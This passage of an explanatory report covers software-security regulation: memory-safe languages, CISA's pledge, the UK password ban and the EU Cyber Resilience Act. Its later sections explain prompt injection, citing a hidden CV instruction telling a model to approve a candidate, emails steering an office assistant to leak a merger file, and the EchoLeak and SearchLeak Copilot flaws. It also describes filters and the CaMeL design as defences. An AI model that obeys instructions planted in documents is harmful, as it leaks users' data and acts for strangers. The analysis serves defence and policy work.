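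These statistics also come from a company that promotes Rust and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million. Malwarebytes' *Android is slowly mastering memory management vulnerabilities* (2022) advised readers to check the source, population and category boundaries of such statistics. The population here is reported vulnerabilities in one company's product, not attacks or losses. Android is also not typical. Google's simulation, which uses numbers similar to Android's, assumes a code base that doubles every six years. A vendor that adds little new code to an old product would gain much less from the same policy.

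### Pledges and roadmaps

The US National Security Agency recommended memory-safe languages in late 2022, after Google had started using them. In December 2023, cybersecurity agencies from several countries asked manufacturers to publish "memory safety roadmaps". According to Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies push for memory safe roadmaps to address software vulnerabilities*, these would include dated phases, a date for using safe languages in new systems, and plans for staff training and for components from other suppliers.

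In May 2024 CISA introduced a voluntary pledge for makers of business software. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* lists its seven goals, which include eliminating entire categories of vulnerability and wider use of multi-factor login. Memory safety is one way to meet the vulnerability goal, but a company could work on SQL injection instead. CISA let signatories decide how to meet each goal and how to show that they had. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* noted that the goals were not legally binding and that CISA would have little recourse against a company that pursued only some of them.

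The pledge, which remains voluntary, began with 68 companies. CISA later counted more than 250, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* gives 367 for mid-2026. The evidence of results is much weaker. Several large signatories told The Record after six months that they had made significant improvements, but in June 2025 CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed only ten companies. Most of the report titles that name a topic concern login security, and only one, from the internet company Cloudflare, mentions reducing classes of vulnerability. Other companies may have published reports elsewhere, but CISA stated on the same page that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge".

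Jack Cable, then a CISA official, defended the gradual approach in an interview with The Record. He said companies were not going to transform everything overnight, and the pledge was helping them make small improvements faster. CISA tracked progress internally but did not intend to remove companies that fell behind, so a buyer can't tell from the list of signatories which ones have done the work they pledged.

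CISA and the FBI were more specific in a list of bad practices, published in October 2024 and revised after 78 public comments. The revised version, *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), calls it dangerous to develop new product lines for critical infrastructure in a memory-unsafe language when a safe alternative is readily available. For existing products, the bad practice is having no published memory-safety roadmap. The revision changed the roadmap deadline from 1 January 2026 to "by the end of 2025". Products whose support is due to end before 2030 are exempt.

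An official would need different information to check each of the two requests. Anyone with the source code can see which language it is in, although people could dispute whether a memory-safe language is "readily available" for, say, a specialised controller chip. The roadmap is closer to a management rule. CISA and the FBI want it to show that the manufacturer will significantly reduce memory-safety flaws, starting with important parts such as network-facing code, and is making a reasonable effort to follow its own plan. An official would need engineers and access to the company to judge that.

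Nobody has had to make that judgement, because the list is non-binding. CISA does not appear to have published how many roadmaps companies produced by the deadline, so it is unclear whether the request changed anything. The list could still gain legal force. Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, reports that some stakeholders saw it as a possible starting point for software liability.

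### Did rules produce the gains?

Google acted on Android's memory-safety flaws because they were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage, not because of government rules. Their share of Android's vulnerabilities had already fallen from 76% to 35% by the end of 2022, before the joint guidance, the pledge or the list of bad practices existed.

Google later found other reasons to keep adopting Rust. Vander Stoep reports that Android's developers reverse medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++, and that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review. The comparison is fairer than most because it covers only Google's own programmers, many of whom work in both languages, but teams may still choose Rust for the tasks that suit it.

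Google's policy also stopped short of banning C++. Its programmers kept adding C++ throughout, and Rust only slightly overtook it in net new lines in 2025. The Android record therefore supports targeting a structural weakness, but it provides little evidence on whether a legal requirement would work as well on companies that have not chosen to make the change themselves.

Google had good reason to invest in prevention because it answers for Android's security and pays for much of the repair work. Manufacturers whose customers bear the cost of attacks and patches have less reason to do so, and the argument for requiring memory-safe languages depends on them. They may also have older code, fewer programmers who know Rust and no spare money for a transition, which makes a requirement both more useful and more expensive.

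### The cost of old code

Manufacturers most often object that they can't afford to rewrite their existing code. The Android policy partly avoids this problem because it applies to new code. CISA and the FBI likewise suggest starting with new components and rewriting high-risk parts over time. But old code that people rarely examine can keep its flaws for years, and there is a lot of it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the two agencies reported in June 2024 that more than half of critical open-source projects were in memory-unsafe languages.

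AI has made it riskier to leave such code alone, because attackers can use models like Claude to search it for flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used Claude to find and disclose 5,087 vulnerabilities of all kinds in 680 open-source projects, and knew of patches for 629. Some disclosures were recent and some fixes may have gone unnoticed, but a known repair rate of about 12% suggests that volunteers patching one flaw at a time will struggle to keep up.

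AI also offers a way to make old code safe without changing its language. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do, and then proves mathematically that the program satisfies it. This used to take experts years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models suit the work because their errors do little damage, since a small, trusted program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again.

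Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass arbitrary data to part of a library. A crash reveals a bug. A fuzzer normally tries as many inputs as time allows. Claude instead had to prove that no input below a certain size could crash the compiled program, and the proof checker Rocq verified every proof.

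The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, far more than people could have written or could read. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

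For each of 239 test programs, the proof guarantees that any input under 64 megabytes will lead to a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed internal check. The guarantee holds for a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a design much less common in servers and laptops than x86. The proof doesn't cover parts of a library that the test program never reaches. It also doesn't rule out wrong answers, so a library that decodes an image incorrectly without crashing still passes. Where Claude had to patch the code first, the proof covers the patched version, and users who keep the old one get no protection. Some of the programs Claude attempted remain unproved.

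Other teams soon reduced some of these limits. On 30 October, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on an x86 processor. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presented proofs that did more than rule out crashes. AI agents at Google DeepMind proved that the unmodified code of Signal's encryption library, in the form that runs on Arm processors, has properties such as forward secrecy, which keeps past messages secret even if someone later steals a key.

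These results change what a vendor can honestly promise, because a proof, unlike a test, can establish that a weakness is absent, within the limits of its model and specification. The checker verifies the Signal proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. An inspector would need to examine those lines, because an error there could make a valid proof worthless in practice. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove and how to model the system.

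Memory safety is unusually easy to specify. The rule that a program must never access memory outside its own means the same thing in an image decoder as in an XML reader, so Anthropic could ask for much the same property 239 times. For Signal, people had to guide an AI agent in writing down what secrecy means in that protocol.

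## Secure-design laws: the UK ban on default passwords and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

American manufacturers can ignore CISA's pledge and its list of bad practices without breaking the law, but Britain and the European Union have made some design rules binding on companies that sell connected products there. Since 29 April 2024, Britain has banned default passwords that every unit of a product shares. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, covering most products with software that can connect to a device or network. Its design duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report attacks on their products, so it combines structural rules with a reporting rule.

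### One password for every camera

In 2016 a program called Mirai spread across the internet by logging in to cameras, video recorders and home routers. It searched for devices that accepted remote logins and tried about 60 username and password pairs, such as "admin" and "admin", that manufacturers had given to whole product lines. It took over hundreds of thousands of devices this way. Mirai's operators used them as a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that can all send traffic to one target. On 21 October 2016 an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach.

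Customers were unlikely to solve this problem by themselves. A hijacked camera usually kept working, so its owner had no reason to complain, and the people who couldn't reach Twitter were not the manufacturer's customers.

Britain responded with the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. The IoT Security Foundation's *UK PSTI Executive Brief* (2024) lists four duties for manufacturers: ensure that passwords are unique and hard to guess, tell people how to report security problems, state how long they will supply security updates, and provide a statement of compliance. Ministers took the technical rules from a British code of practice, advice from the National Cyber Security Centre and a European standard, ETSI EN 303 645, according to Taylor Wessing's *Draft security requirements for IoT products covered by PSTI Act published* (2023). The code has 13 guidelines,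 but only the subjects of the first three became law. The rule on updates allows a manufacturer to offer very short support as long as it says so.

A schedule to *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) requires each unit to have a unique password or one chosen by the user. Manufacturers can't number passwords in sequence from "camera0001" or use the serial number as the password, although they may derive a password from the serial number with an accepted cryptographic method. The rule applies once the product has left its factory default state, so cameras can ship with the same starting password if the buyer has to replace it during setup.

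An official needs very little engineering knowledge to enforce most of the password rule. They can set up two cameras of the same model in an hour and see whether they share a password. Detecting a pattern in the passwords takes a larger sample, and finding a hidden maintenance account takes more skill. Hidden accounts matter because some of the devices that Mirai hijacked had fixed passwords that their owners could neither see nor change.

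### Enforcement in Britain

The manufacturer declares that it has complied, and importers and retailers have duties too, according to the government's guidance, *Regulations* (2024). No laboratory tests these products before sale. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the law. It can order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it, and can impose a penalty of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

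It is unclear how often OPSS has used these powers. Mishcon de Reya's *New connectable products regime* (2024) reported that the office would take a risk-based approach. Its published list of enforcement actions from October 2025 to March 2026 has headings for construction products and product safety, but none for product security. OPSS may have settled password cases with a letter, which would be reasonable if the company fixed the problem. But it also has to divide its attention between passwords and physical dangers. In 2025–26, according to its delivery report, it led a national response to more than 103,000 dangerous tumble dryers. Britain's password rule is easy to check, but there is little public evidence that anyone is checking it or of how many products have changed because of it.

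California acted before the UK and the EU, and since January 2020 its law has required connected devices to have "reasonable" security features. If a device has a login that can be reached from outside the local network, the law treats a unique password, or a forced password change at first use, as reasonable. This gives manufacturers a specific way to meet a vague duty, but only for passwords.

Neither law would have stopped every variant of Mirai. In November 2016, one variant spread through home routers whose remote-management software ran text from outsiders as commands, a flaw that a router could have even with a strong password. About 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers had trouble with their connections.

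### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The requirements in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), are meant to set objectives without depending on a particular technology. They are listed in Annex I, which does not contain the word "password". A manufacturer must assess the security risks of its product, then build it to provide "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". Annex I also lists thirteen more specific properties, and the manufacturer uses its risk assessment to decide which ones apply and how.

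Some of these properties are features an inspector can look for. The product must be able to receive security updates, with automatic installation switched on by default where applicable. It must record relevant internal activity, unless the user opts out, and let users permanently delete their data. Other properties are closer to output rules. The product must keep data confidential, protect data and commands from unauthorised changes, and keep its essential functions available after an incident. The Act gives encryption as an example of how to protect confidentiality, but the manufacturer chooses the means.

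Products must also have a secure configuration by default. For a camera, this would rule out a shared password. It would probably also rule out leaving remote login on unnecessarily, which the British rule does not address. A business customer can agree to different settings for a product made to order.

The best-known requirement is that products must go on sale "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The European Union defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". The requirement covers individual vulnerabilities, whereas the Defense Department's sample contract bans whole types of weakness. A manufacturer can therefore meet the EU requirement while selling a product full of undiscovered SQL injection flaws, although that might well breach the general duty to provide appropriate security.

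A manufacturer's obligations depend heavily on the word "known", which the Act does not define. AI tools now find so many flaws in open-source software that a manufacturer building a router from open-source components may learn of dozens of unpatched ones in the week before launch. It will then have to fix each flaw, replace the component or show that nobody could exploit the flaw in that router. This gives manufacturers an incentive to look less carefully, so that they know of fewer flaws. The Act limits this incentive by also requiring regular security tests and a machine-readable list of at least the product's top-level components.

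Those two duties are among the eight for handling vulnerabilities in the second part of Annex I. Manufacturers must also fix flaws without delay, normally supply security updates free of charge, publish information about the flaws they fix and provide an address for reporting new ones. Most of these are management rules in Coglianese and Lazer's terms. They continue to apply after sale, when a company might otherwise lose interest.

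### How standards turn duties into checks

An inspector can check for a shared password more directly than for "an appropriate level of cybersecurity". European product law deals with this through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A standard on routers might state which services must be off by default, how the router should verify an update and how to test both. Manufacturers don't have to use the standard, but once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the duties it covers. A manufacturer that doesn't follow the standard must describe its own solutions in the technical file and be ready to defend them.

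Many of these standards were unfinished in mid-2026. The minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026) record that in June the Commission was assessing the draft on risk management for the third time and still discussing the one on handling vulnerabilities. Four standards for processors, controllers and smartcards were close to final, while many others for particular products had yet to go out for public comment. Most products fall outside the Act's special categories, and the Commission was also preparing to request standards for these.

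The special categories determine who checks a product. The rules, as the EU set them out in a notice to the WTO, the World Trade Organization, become stricter with the damage that a compromised product could do:

| Category | Examples | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most software and devices | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, operating systems, routers, baby monitors | The manufacturer if it follows harmonised standards, common specifications or a European certification scheme; otherwise an outside body |
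| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant processors | An outside body |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An outside body |

Under one common procedure, the outside body studies the technical file, examines samples of critical parts and tests whether the manufacturer has applied the standards correctly. If the manufacturer used its own solution instead, the body has to judge whether it meets the requirement. If satisfied, the body issues a certificate, but it needs the manufacturer's consent to publish its evaluation report, so buyers will often know that a product passed without knowing how.

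Late standards create extra work for outside assessors. A company that makes password managers can check its own product if a suitable standard exists, but otherwise it must find an assessor. Member states are supposed to have enough assessors by the end of 2026. Participants at the June meeting expected competition for assessors to grow, partly because makers of ordinary products may also want an outside certificate.

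### Reports within 24 hours

The reporting duty covers two kinds of event. An actively exploited vulnerability is one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without permission. A severe incident is one that affects, or could affect, a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or that has led or could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's network. When a manufacturer becomes aware of either, it has three deadlines:

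- an early warning within 24 hours;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours, with an initial assessment and any measures that users can take;
- a final report, due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available for a vulnerability, or one month after the 72-hour notification for an incident.

If no fix or workaround for a vulnerability becomes available, the final report is never due, although the authorities can ask for an interim report. The manufacturer must also tell affected users.

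This duty does not depend on harm. Suppose a criminal uses a flaw in an email program to send a merger file to an address that turns out to be dead. The manufacturer must report the flaw once it has reliable evidence of the attack, even though nobody received the file. The AI Act's harm-based definition of a serious incident would probably not cover this case. But if a friendly researcher finds the flaw first, as happened with Microsoft's Copilot, the manufacturer has no duty to report it. The Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone report such flaws and near misses voluntarily, but the reporting platform can't accept voluntary reports yet, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

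The platform opened on 11 September 2026, the day the reporting duty began. A manufacturer files one report to the response team of a single member state, usually the one where it makes its security decisions, and that team passes it on to the other countries where the product is sold. Markovic (2026) points out in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that a company with several affected product lines has to type each notification into a web form, because the platform has no automated connection. The form is only in English. A report sent to the wrong country's team may be invalid, in which case the manufacturer has to send it again.

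The reporting platform had some early faults. It started the countdown to the second deadline when the manufacturer submitted the early warning, rather than when the manufacturer became aware of the event, so a company that filed its warning after two hours could see its notification marked overdue at hour 50. ENISA promised to correct this. It also had to explain what to do about notifications sent by mistake, which only the national team can close. ENISA released an upgraded version on 20 October, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

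These are ordinary problems for new software. Whether manufacturers are reporting matters more, and ENISA's pages on the platform gave no count in October. Smaller companies may struggle most. In an ENISA survey from early 2026, summarised in the European Commission's minutes, small and medium-sized firms were weakest at incident response and lifecycle management. The 24-hour deadline starts only when a company notices an attack, so a company that misses one has nothing to report.

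### How reports could improve design

The response teams must pass relevant information from the reports to market surveillance authorities, the national inspectors who enforce the Act's design duties. These reports help inspectors decide which products to examine closely, so they don't have to examine every product in the same depth. An inspector who learns that attackers have exploited a router can demand the manufacturer's risk assessment, test results and component list. If the flaw was familiar, or if the manufacturer knew about it before sale, the inspector has grounds to act. Fines for breaching the main design and reporting duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

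For now, only the Act's reporting duties apply. They cover products already on the market as well as new ones, so from late 2026 inspectors may receive reports about routers that they can't yet judge against Annex I. Most routers sold before 11 December 2027 will never have to meet Annex I unless the manufacturer substantially changes them. There is still a good argument for starting with reports, because regulators and standards writers can learn from them, before the design duties begin, which flaws attackers use.

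A manufacturer's final report on a severe incident must give the threat or root cause that probably triggered it. A final report on an exploited vulnerability must describe the flaw, its severity and impact, the fix and any available information about the attacker, but the European Union does not explicitly require the manufacturer to identify the underlying weakness. An analyst may be able to find that weakness through the vulnerability's CVE number, though MITRE's staff found labelling errors. ENISA must publish an analysis of trends for a group of national authorities every two years, and the first is due by September 2028. The design duties will have applied for nine months by then, so the analysis may come too late to shape the first standards.

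Manufacturers also have mixed incentives to report attacks. The Act provides that a notification does not by itself increase their liability, but it can still lead an inspector to an older breach. A company worried about this has a reason to decide that its evidence of an attack isn't yet "reliable".

### Products that contain AI

Containing AI does not exempt software from the Act. The Act lists general-purpose virtual assistants for the smart home as "important" products, in the same class as browsers and routers. It does not name AI agents that read office email, so the manufacturer of such an agent can check the product itself unless the agent's main function puts it in another special category. Yet the agent may have access to far more valuable information than a smart-home assistant does.

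The Act covers an online service only when a product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the service or had it designed. If a company sells an email program that sends each message to the company's own language model, the model's service is part of the product. If the program relies on another company's independent service, the Act may not cover that service, and an assistant that people use only through a website may not be a covered product. Many AI agents work in one of these last two ways, so the Act could leave gaps in its coverage of them. The EU's separate law on network security applies to larger cloud providers, but it mainly regulates how they manage their own risks.

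Where the Act does apply, its duty to protect "commands" from manipulation that the user has not authorised fits prompt injection well, and could describe the trust boundary missing from the office assistant. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is harder to apply because the Act does not settle how strictly to read it. If every assistant built on a language model might obey a hidden instruction, a strict reading could keep all of them off the market, while a lenient one would let manufacturers treat the problem as a normal risk. A manufacturer could plausibly argue that its assistant is not exploitable in practice because it can't send anything without a person's approval.

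Some products must also satisfy the AI Act, whose Article 15 requires cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems. To avoid testing twice, the Cyber Resilience Act treats such a product as meeting that requirement if it complies with Annex I and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection Article 15 requires. The manufacturer must consider attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data. The AI Act's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply. The European Commission was preparing guidance on the overlap, including incident reports, and hoped to adopt it by the end of 2026.

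### A narrow rule or a broad duty

The British rule's clarity helps companies as well as inspectors. An engineer can read it in a few minutes and know what to change, and a small manufacturer doesn't need a lawyer to find out whether it can sell every camera with the password "admin". But the rule's scope is narrow and fixed. If attackers stop guessing passwords and use flaws in the update system instead, Parliament or ministers have to write another rule.

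The European Act already makes the manufacturer responsible for that flaw. The drawback is that people outside the legislature decide much of what the duty means in practice. Most members of standards committees come from industry, which knows the products best and also pays for compliance. Once products that meet a standard are presumed to comply with the Act, an inspector who thinks the standard is too weak has to argue against a manufacturer that followed it exactly. Until the standard exists, manufacturers have only their own risk assessments to rely on, and two careful companies may reach different conclusions about similar products.

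The contrast is only partial, because Britain's password rule also came from a standard. Ministers waited until experts agreed on 13 good practices and then turned a few of them into law. The EU could get some of the same clarity if its standards contain equally concrete clauses. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, member states can't add their own cybersecurity conditions for selling a covered product, but a ministry can demand more in its contracts, including that the product have none of the weaknesses on MITRE's list.

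Much then depends on whether officials can recognise a bad clause in a standard. In January 2025 the Commission accepted security standards under an older EU law on radio equipment, but withheld the presumption of conformity from products that let users go without a password. Its staff could spot that flaw because the right answer on passwords had been familiar for years. There is no comparable agreement on how to stop an AI agent from obeying instructions in a stranger's email, so they would find a standard on that much harder to judge.

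## Prompt injection and the missing boundary between instructions and data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that text from an untrusted source ends up working as a command. The remedy for SQL injection relies on a boundary between instructions and data, which databases have and language models lack. A standards committee that copied this remedy by requiring the same boundary inside a model would be requiring something nobody knows how to build.

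### Why a parameterised query works

Suppose a website lets visitors look up an employee's phone number by name. A careless programmer builds the database command by joining pieces of text:

```
command = "SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = '" + typed_name + "'"
database.run(command)
```

The database uses the single quotation marks to find where the name begins and ends. If a visitor types O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the name after the O, and the database treats "Brien" as part of the command and returns an error. An attacker can instead type a command of their own after the apostrophe, and the database will run it.

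A parameterised query sends the two parts separately:

```
command = "SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = ?"
database.run(command, [typed_name])
```

The database first reads the command and works out its structure, including which table to search and which column to compare. It then puts the name where the question mark is, as a value to look for. The structure can no longer change, so the database treats an apostrophe in the name as part of the name. The question mark can stand for a value but not for a table name, so a program that lets visitors choose the table needs another check, such as a list of permitted tables.

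Even a dependable fix for SQL injection took a long time to spread. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that attackers have used SQL injection for nearly 30 years, with attacks peaking around 2010. After a decade of data leaks, developers adopted better defaults, and he now considers the flaw rare in websites. It is still on MITRE's 2025 list of dangerous weaknesses, so many programmers evidently still build queries by joining text together.

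### Why a language model has no equivalent

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. When an employee asks the office assistant for a summary, the software around the model assembles one long sequence from the vendor's standing instructions, the employee's request and the morning's mail. Developers put markers between these parts, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes the model likely to give the vendor's instructions more weight than the mail, but it doesn't guarantee this the way a database's fixed command structure does.

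David C is a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published his argument on 8 December 2025. His example is a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements of a job. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model may do so, because it treats both the recruiter's question and the hidden sentence as text to continue. David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. Developers can detect attacks, train models to favour real instructions or label the data, but all of these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one.

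David C therefore prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a language model will remain confusable, so developers should limit what a confused model can do.

Schneier reached a similar view in 2024 by comparing language models with the telephone network. The free-call whistles stopped working after AT&T redesigned its switches in the 1980s to send commands on a separate channel from voices. He doesn't see how to do the same with a language model, since a model is useful partly because data changes its behaviour. If an employee asks the assistant to answer a client in the client's own style, the client's email has to influence what the assistant writes. Obeying the email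 is a more extreme form of the same influence, and it is hard to say exactly where using the email as a guide becomes obeying it.

These arguments explain why no model comes with a guarantee today, but they don't prove that a guarantee is impossible. Schneier expects someone to separate the two paths eventually. David C is more pessimistic and argues that developers can at best make attacks less likely or less damaging. The arguments also don't establish a minimum failure rate. A failure rate that is tolerable in an assistant that summarises public news may be far too high in one with access to merger files.

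One of Schneier's readers objected that people can also be tricked, yet companies still employ them. Schneier replied that the interesting questions are how often people and AI systems make mistakes and whether they make the same kinds, since society has had thousands of years to learn about human mistakes. The scale also differs, because a con artist has to persuade each clerk separately, while wording that works on one copy of an assistant will probably work on many others.

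### What a catalogue entry can do without a fix

MITRE added a list of AI weaknesses to its catalogue in April 2026. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* has 17 entries, of which only four are specific to AI:

- CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection;
- CWE-1426, for products that use a generative model's output without checking it properly;
- CWE-1434, for settings that make a model produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs;
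- CWE-1039, for image or sound recognition that altered inputs can fool.

The other 13 are older weaknesses that often occur in products with AI, such as command injection, missing authorisation and "execution with unnecessary privileges", which MITRE also calls "excessive agency".

CWE-1427 is a subtype of command injection, and some of MITRE's advice reads as if the usual remedy, cleaning user input, would work. MITRE rates this remedy as highly effective, which is much too optimistic for email, and concedes in the same entry that a model often can't distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones. One of its examples is a joke-telling agent whose standing instructions contain a secret code. MITRE first adds instructions never to reveal the code, and considers the risk much lower as a result. It then suggests a design that keeps the code out of the prompt, so that the model can't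 reveal it.

MITRE acknowledges these difficulties, noting that it is still hard to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses they exploit. "Prompt injection" is itself the name of an attack. Version 5.0 of the catalogue, released in October 2026, added a way to record stages of development that exist only in AI, and the prompt injection entry now lists training as one stage where the weakness can be introduced.

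Counts of prompt injection flaws are not very informative yet. By mid-November 2026, GCVE's page listed 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, but not the 2025 Copilot flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish government copy of that flaw's record from August 2025, lists it as command injection, while GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) now lists it under the broader category of injection. If the best-known case is missing from the count, a ranking based on frequency will understate the problem.

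A catalogue entry still has some use when no complete fix exists, because it gives researchers, vendors and buyers a common name and a list of partial defences. MITRE also intends its AI list partly to let customers state minimum expectations. But a buyer could not sensibly use the Defense Department's sample clause to demand software free of CWE-1427, because no vendor of an email assistant could honestly sign such a clause. The buyer would do better to name the entries for unnecessary privileges and missing authorisation, which concern what the surrounding software lets the model do. An inspector can check for both by comparing the assistant's permissions with its tasks.

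### EchoLeak and the limits of patching

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that researchers at the security company Aim Security discovered the Copilot flaw in January 2025, named it EchoLeak and told Microsoft about it. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further security issues around the flaw in May, and had finished the repair by the time Aim published its findings on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, thought five months was very long for such a repair, and said one reason was that Microsoft's teams had to learn about a new kind of vulnerability.

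The repair worked well as a patch. Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, so Microsoft could fix it for every customer at once. The company said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. But because the service is hosted, customers can't examine the repair and have to take Microsoft's word for it.

But the cause remained. Gruss told Goldman that agents have a basic design flaw because they use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points and failed, in his view because AI is so unpredictable and gives attackers so many ways in. Aim sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in alarming people, but the NCSC sells no such product and gives the same diagnosis.

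In June 2026 Microsoft patched another serious flaw in Copilot, which the security company Varonis had found and named SearchLeak. McCann (2026), in *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*, reports that the flaw could expose a user's emails, documents and meeting notes after one click on a link. The researchers had to get past three of Microsoft's safeguards. McCann argues that such safeguards treat symptoms, because the model still has trouble telling a user's instructions from a stranger's.

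That is mostly right, but it undervalues the patches. One of the three faults was in the timing of how Copilot displayed its answers, an ordinary programming problem that engineers can fix for good. MITRE's staff likewise observe that many reported AI vulnerabilities come down to weaknesses found in all kinds of software. Each repair removes one route for an attack, but engineers can't be sure that they have closed them all, however many repairs they make. Other vendors also can't simply copy these repairs the way every web developer can copy a parameterised query. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that he had already seen the same pattern in a dozen products.

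### Filters and training

The easiest defence is a filter that blocks malicious instructions before the model reads them. Some filters search for known phrases, and others use a second model to judge the text. David C advises developers to be wary of phrase filters because attackers can keep rephrasing an instruction. Schneier points out that the second model needs protection too, because an attacker can try prompt injection on it.

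A filter's success rate can give a false sense of safety. If a filter stops a fraction p of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − pⁿ

If a hypothetical filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A real attacker would probably do better, because people learn from their failures. Adaptive testing, in which testers adjust their attacks to the defence, has defeated many published filters.

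Other defences try to make the model itself more resistant. Developers can train it to put the vendor's instructions first and the user's second, and to give text inside a document no authority. They can also label the document as data (spotlighting) or repeat the user's request after it (prompt sandwiching). Microsoft's researchers found that labelling makes attacks harder. These methods require little extra computation at the time of use, and they protect against attacks that a list of forbidden phrases would miss.

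The protection is a tendency of the model, so an inspector can't confirm it by examining the design. Regulators have to rely on attack tests, with the limits already described. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) similarly argues that prompt-based defences and extra training provide no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. These defences are a sensible additional layer, especially since they discourage unskilled attackers, but a company shouldn't give an assistant more powerful tools because of them.

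### How CaMeL keeps a stranger's text from choosing actions

The remaining kind of defence limits what can happen if a stranger's text fools the model. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted material. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together.

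Suppose an employee tells the office assistant, "Find the new client's address in today's mail and send her the agenda." CaMeL would handle the request in five steps.

1. A "privileged" model reads the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
mail = read_inbox("today")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the new client's address", mail)
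send_email(address, attachment="agenda.pdf")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the plan. It fetches the mail and attaches a label to it that records where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities.

3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the mail and returns an email address. It has no tools. If a stranger's message tells it to send the merger file, it can't, and the plan contains no step that would do so.

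4. The interpreter stores the address with a label showing that it came from the mail. This matters because an attacker has one move left, which is to make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The plan would then be correct, but the agenda would go to the attacker.

5. Before the interpreter sends anything, it runs a security policy, a small function that looks at the tool, the recipient, the attachment and their labels, and allows or refuses the action. A company might allow a public agenda to go to an address found in an email but refuse to let a confidential file go there.

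CaMeL resembles a parameterised query. Its privileged model sets the structure of the task before any outside text arrives, and that text can then only fill in values. This puts the missing boundary in the software around the model, where it holds however persuasive the outside text is.

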